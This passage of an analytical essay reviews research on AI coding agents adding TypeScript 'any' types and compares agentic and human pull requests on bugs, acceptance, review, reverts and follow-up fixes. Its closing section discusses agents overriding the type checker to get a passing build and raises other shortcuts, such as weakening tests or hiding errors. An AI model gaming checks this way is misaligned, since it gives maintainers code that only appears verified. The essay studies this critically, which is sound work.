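Suppose a project gains 1,000 new `any`s, 10% of them hide a mistake, tests and reviewers miss half of those mistakes, and users trigger 40% of the mistakes they miss. The result is 20 failures. An agent that adds nine times as many `any`s would cause no more failures than a human if its `any`s hid a mistake only a ninth as often, for example because most of them were in test code. Lee and colleagues measured only the number of new `any`s. Nobody seems to have measured the other three quantities for agents and humans.

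### Does `any` go with bugs?

Bogner and Merkel compared the number of `any`s per line in 305 TypeScript applications with four measures of quality. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The average application had about one `any` per 100 lines.

| Quality measure | Correlation with `any`s per line |
|---|---|
| Code smells per line | 0.26 |
| Cognitive complexity per line (how hard the code is to follow) | 0.19 |
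| Average time a bug report stays open | 0.17 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | Not significant |

These correlations are weak. Squaring 0.26 gives about 0.07, so `any` use accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in how the applications rank on code smells. A common cause could also explain the correlations, since a team in a hurry may write both more `any`s and more tangled functions.

Only the last measure concerns how often bugs occur, and it showed no significant link with `any`. The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.26 more than nine times out of ten, so a link as strong as the one with code smells is unlikely. But the measure counts commits whose messages mention fixing a bug, so it also depends on how developers word their messages and how hard they look for bugs. By the same measure, TypeScript applications had over 60% more bug fixes per commit than JavaScript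 ones, which have no type checker. Either type checking prevents fewer bugs than its supporters think, or the measure mostly reflects other differences between projects. The study therefore leaves open whether `any` causes bugs.

An earlier study by Gao and colleagues, which Bogner and Merkel cite, gives more direct evidence that types prevent some bugs. It examined 400 real bugs in JavaScript projects and found that TypeScript would have prevented 60 of them, or 15%. That is the benefit of adding types to a program that has none, and a single `any` gives up only a small part of it. But an `any` that an agent adds just after the compiler has reported an error is probably much more likely than average to hide a mistake.

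### How many TypeScript bugs are type errors?

In *From Logic to Toolchains*, Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026) sorted 633 bugs from 16 open-source TypeScript projects into 11 categories. Two researchers labelled some of the bugs by hand. A small language model trained on those labels sorted the rest, and the researchers checked the cases where its confidence was low.

The paper's table lists 75 type errors, or 11.8% of the bugs, although the text gives 12.4%. The largest category was faulty build tools and configuration, with 172 bugs. Only four bugs were run-time exceptions, the category for crashes such as calling a method on `undefined`.

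The type errors include cases where someone bypassed the checker with `as any`, but also wrong annotations and misused generics, which don't bypass it. The share of bugs caused by `any` could therefore be well below 11.8%. It could also be higher, because `any` can contribute to bugs in other categories, such as "API misuse", which accounted for another 88 bugs. One of the paper's examples of API misuse is calling `map`, a function for lists, on a piece of text. The compiler normally rejects that call, so the value probably had the type `any` or a wrong type.

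How much a ninefold increase in `any` matters depends heavily on this unknown share. If bugs caused by `any` rise in proportion to the number of `any`s, a project where these bugs were 1% of the total would have 8% more bugs overall, and a project where they were 6% would have 48% more. Tang and colleagues didn't separate AI-written code from human code or count the `any`s that caused no bug, so their data can't narrow this range.

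### The acceptance rates

Lee and colleagues were surprised that maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agentic pull requests in their sample and only 25.3% of the human ones. They suggest that projects may be unintentionally accumulating technical debt (repair work left for later). But they never define acceptance, and the human figure is hard to believe.

Maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agentic pull requests and 2.6% of the human ones, but most of the human ones were neither accepted nor rejected. Among the pull requests with a decision, the acceptance rate was 52% for agents and 91% for humans, whereas agents had the higher rate across all pull requests.

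Other studies of AIDev found much higher acceptance rates for human pull requests than the 25.3% in the TypeScript study. Ogenrwot and Businge analysed 5,081 merged pull requests out of the 6,618 human ones in the Mining Challenge data, or 77%. In Kraishan's smaller sample, maintainers had merged 3,076 of 4,027 human pull requests, or 76%. At that rate, about 206 of the 269 human pull requests in the TypeScript study would have been merged, rather than 68.

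Kraishan's counts also give a merge rate for each agent, which can be set beside the acceptance rates that Lee and colleagues report.

| Author | Merged, all kinds of pull request (Kraishan) | Accepted, type-related only (Lee and colleagues) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 60.3% | 22 |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 50.6% | 15 |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 50.0% | 9 |
| Devin | 53.8% | 42.4% | 11 |
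| Copilot | 43.0% | 33.0% | 10 |
| Human | 76.4% | 25.3% | 51 |

The five agents rank in the same order in both columns, so "accepted" probably means "merged" for them, and type-related work may be harder to get merged. The gap between the columns is more than twice as large for humans as for any agent, so Lee and colleagues probably had incomplete information about the human pull requests or determined their status differently.

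Lee and colleagues may have started from merged human pull requests only. Their starting set had 5,080 human pull requests, one fewer than the merged ones that Ogenrwot and Businge analysed. If they did, all 269 human pull requests in their final sample were merged, and the 25.3% measures something else, perhaps recorded approvals. The near match doesn't prove this, and the acceptance gap is too uncertain to quote until someone checks the replication package. The gap's published effect size doesn't fit the sample either.

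This could also affect the main result. If the human group contains only merged code, its seemingly undecided pull requests were finished work, and their authors may have replaced some `any`s during review. The agentic group, however, includes the 42.6% of agentic pull requests that maintainers rejected. Part of the ninefold difference could then come from whether the code passed review. Counting only merged pull requests in both groups would remove this problem.

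*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate sample of about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. Maintainers merged pull requests by Claude Code and Codex more often than those by humans, and pull requests by Copilot and Devin less often.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

A merge would be good evidence about types if someone had checked them first. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of AIDev's 33,596 curated agentic pull requests. Another 22.7% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and people had taken part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

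In projects with both agentic and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agentic ones and 30.8% of the human ones. The low overall figure comes largely from projects where people seldom leave reviews, so it is not evidence that maintainers accept agents' code without review while they check human code.

In those shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agentic pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix the failing test", compared with 1.6% of those on human pull requests. Most of the other comments count as human review, but that category includes remarks as short as "thanks" or "looks good to me", so a recorded human review doesn't mean that anyone examined the types.

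Someone may have read the code even if GitHub shows no review, as Duma and colleagues point out. In the sample of Popescu and colleagues, half of the merged Codex pull requests were merged within 30 seconds of opening, while the median for humans was about 24 minutes. Thirty seconds is too short for a real review on GitHub, but the user may have read the code in Codex beforehand. Some of Codex's higher acceptance rate may come from this earlier check, which GitHub doesn't record.

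Merge decisions show which changes maintainers wanted, and type safety is at most a small part of that. Even a careful reviewer may merge code that contains an `any`, because the code compiles, the tests pass, and the feature may be worth having despite one unchecked value. Rejections are no better as evidence of reliability, since *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests.

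### Reverts, follow-up fixes and breaking changes

Outcomes after the merge are closer to what people mean by reliability. Three studies compare agents and humans on these outcomes, but none recorded whether the code contained an escape hatch.

| Outcome | Agentic | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Revert within 90 days (Kraishan) | Codex 6.1%, Claude Code 10.5%, Cursor 11.4%, Copilot 12.5%, Devin 14.5% | 11.5% |
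| Verified follow-up fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Possible breaking change, per changed Python file (Ferdous and colleagues) | 3.45% | 7.40% |

In Kraishan's data, only Codex and Devin had pull requests reverted (undone later) at rates that differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain. His method probably counts too many reverts, because it includes any later revert message on the pull request's most-changed file, even if the revert undid a different change. This is most likely in busy files. Codex's low rate may also partly reflect the projects missing from the human sample.

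Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked more carefully that each correction belonged to the original change. They looked for a later pull request that was labelled as a fix and changed at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether the later pull request repaired something the first had introduced. A researcher checked 60 of the pairs the model had accepted and found that 54 were right.

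Within the same projects and over the same period, merged agentic pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing such a fix, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39. The interval is wide because only 74 agentic and 95 human pull requests had a fix. In 69.6% of the cases where an agent's work needed fixing, the same agent opened the fix. The method misses corrections that a developer makes without a separate, labelled pull request. If people who use agents open one for every small repair, agents' work would look worse than it is.

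Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, studied breaking changes, such as renaming a function that other code may call. Their program compared the structure of Python files before and after each commit. The abstract presents 3.45% and 7.40% as rates for writing new code, but the results section shows that they cover all five kinds of task in the study. Rates differ considerably between the five kinds.

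| Task | Agentic | Human |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents had the lower rate for features and bug fixes and the higher rate for the other three categories. Ferdous and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. The human sample has about 36 changed files per pull request, counting a file once for each commit that changes it, and the agentic sample has about five. A few very large pull requests could therefore strongly affect the human rates. A breaking change can also be deliberate, and it does no harm if no other code uses the function.

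Breaking changes are still relevant to `any`, because types are what normally reveals them. Suppose someone renames the field `total` to `amount` but leaves these two functions as they were:

```ts
interface Order { amount: number }       // was: total

const a = (order: Order) => order.total; // compile error
const b = (order: any) => order.total;   // compiles, returns undefined
```

The compiler finds the forgotten use in `a` but not in `b`. An `any` that was harmless when written can hide a mistake in a later refactoring. If agents do break more code when they refactor TypeScript, they would do the most damage in projects where earlier pull requests left many `any`s. Ferdous and colleagues studied only Python, so this is a guess.

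Popescu and colleagues measured how long new code lasts. Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines after three days. The share was lower for every agent, but the differences were small (Cliff's deltas between −0.05 and −0.14). Developers also rewrite code because their plans change, so early rewriting is weaker evidence of a defect than a verified fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a survival analysis by Rahman and Shihab in which, by contrast, agents' code was changed less often than human code, but more often to correct something.

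### Do agents that add more `any` need more repairs?

Nobody has linked individual `any`s to later repairs, but the published figures for the five agents allow a crude check.

| Agent | `any`s added for each one removed | Reverts | Follow-up fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 2.46 | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Codex | 2.34 | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Devin | between 1 and 2.34 | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Claude Code | between 1 and 2.34 | 10.5% | 3.2% |
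| Copilot | below 1 | 12.5% | 3.5% |

Cursor and Codex have the highest `any` ratios and also the highest rates of follow-up fixes. With five agents, the same two would rank highest in both columns by chance one time in ten. The Cursor and Claude Code rates are based on only 153 and 63 merged pull requests. The revert rates don't fit the pattern. Codex has by far the lowest, and Copilot, which removed more `any`s than it added, is slightly above the human level. The columns come from different sets of pull requests, and the last two cover every language.

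A proper test would follow individual TypeScript pull requests with and without a new escape hatch, in the same projects, and check whether later fixes changed the unchecked code. It would need far more data than Lee and colleagues had. If fixes were needed for 4% of pull requests without an escape hatch and 6% of those with one, a study would need about 1,900 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Their TypeScript study had about 320 accepted pull requests in total, calculated from its acceptance figures.

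### A pull request measures more than the model

Even if researchers found such a link, it wouldn't measure a model's reliability, because a finished pull request also depends on the tool around the model, the instructions, the task and the people who edit or review the code.

AIDev's labels identify the product, such as Cursor or Copilot, not the model that wrote the code. Cursor lets users choose among models from several companies, so its ratio of 2.46 may be an average over quite different models. Two products that use the same model could also produce very different counts, because their tools and the projects' rules differ.

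Copilot's favourable ratio shows how hard it is to isolate the model's effect. About half of the Copilot pull requests in the sample of Popescu and colleagues were linked to an issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and planned work, compared with about 8% of the human ones and few of the Codex ones. If maintainers often gave Copilot written clean-up tasks, such as replacing `any` in a certain folder, it would remove many `any`s whatever model it used. This may not matter to a maintainer choosing between products, since the project will use the whole product, but a researcher studying the model's behaviour has to hold the tool, instructions and task constant.

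### Old data and new models

The agentic pull requests in AIDev end in July 2025, though Kraishan was still using the dataset in September 2026. Popescu and colleagues' sample ends in August 2025. While researchers collected the data, the companies were changing their agents, usually without a visible version number. All of this code predates the models in use in December 2026.

The ratio of nine is therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent writes `any`. Newer models are much better at working out types, so they should resort to `any` less often. But developers now give agents longer tasks with less supervision, which could increase its use. The ranking of the five products on each of these measures is also out of date, because their underlying models have changed.

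Agents in 2025 added `any` to real projects more often than humans did, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. So the models would sometimes override the type checker, at least in the tools and projects of the time. That is a good reason to test newer models for the same habit, especially if their training still rewards only a successful build and passing tests.

A model's use of `any` is much weaker evidence that it will take other shortcuts, such as weakening a test or hiding an error. Evidence of a general habit would have to show the same model overriding different kinds of checks, in different tools, when it could have written a proper solution.
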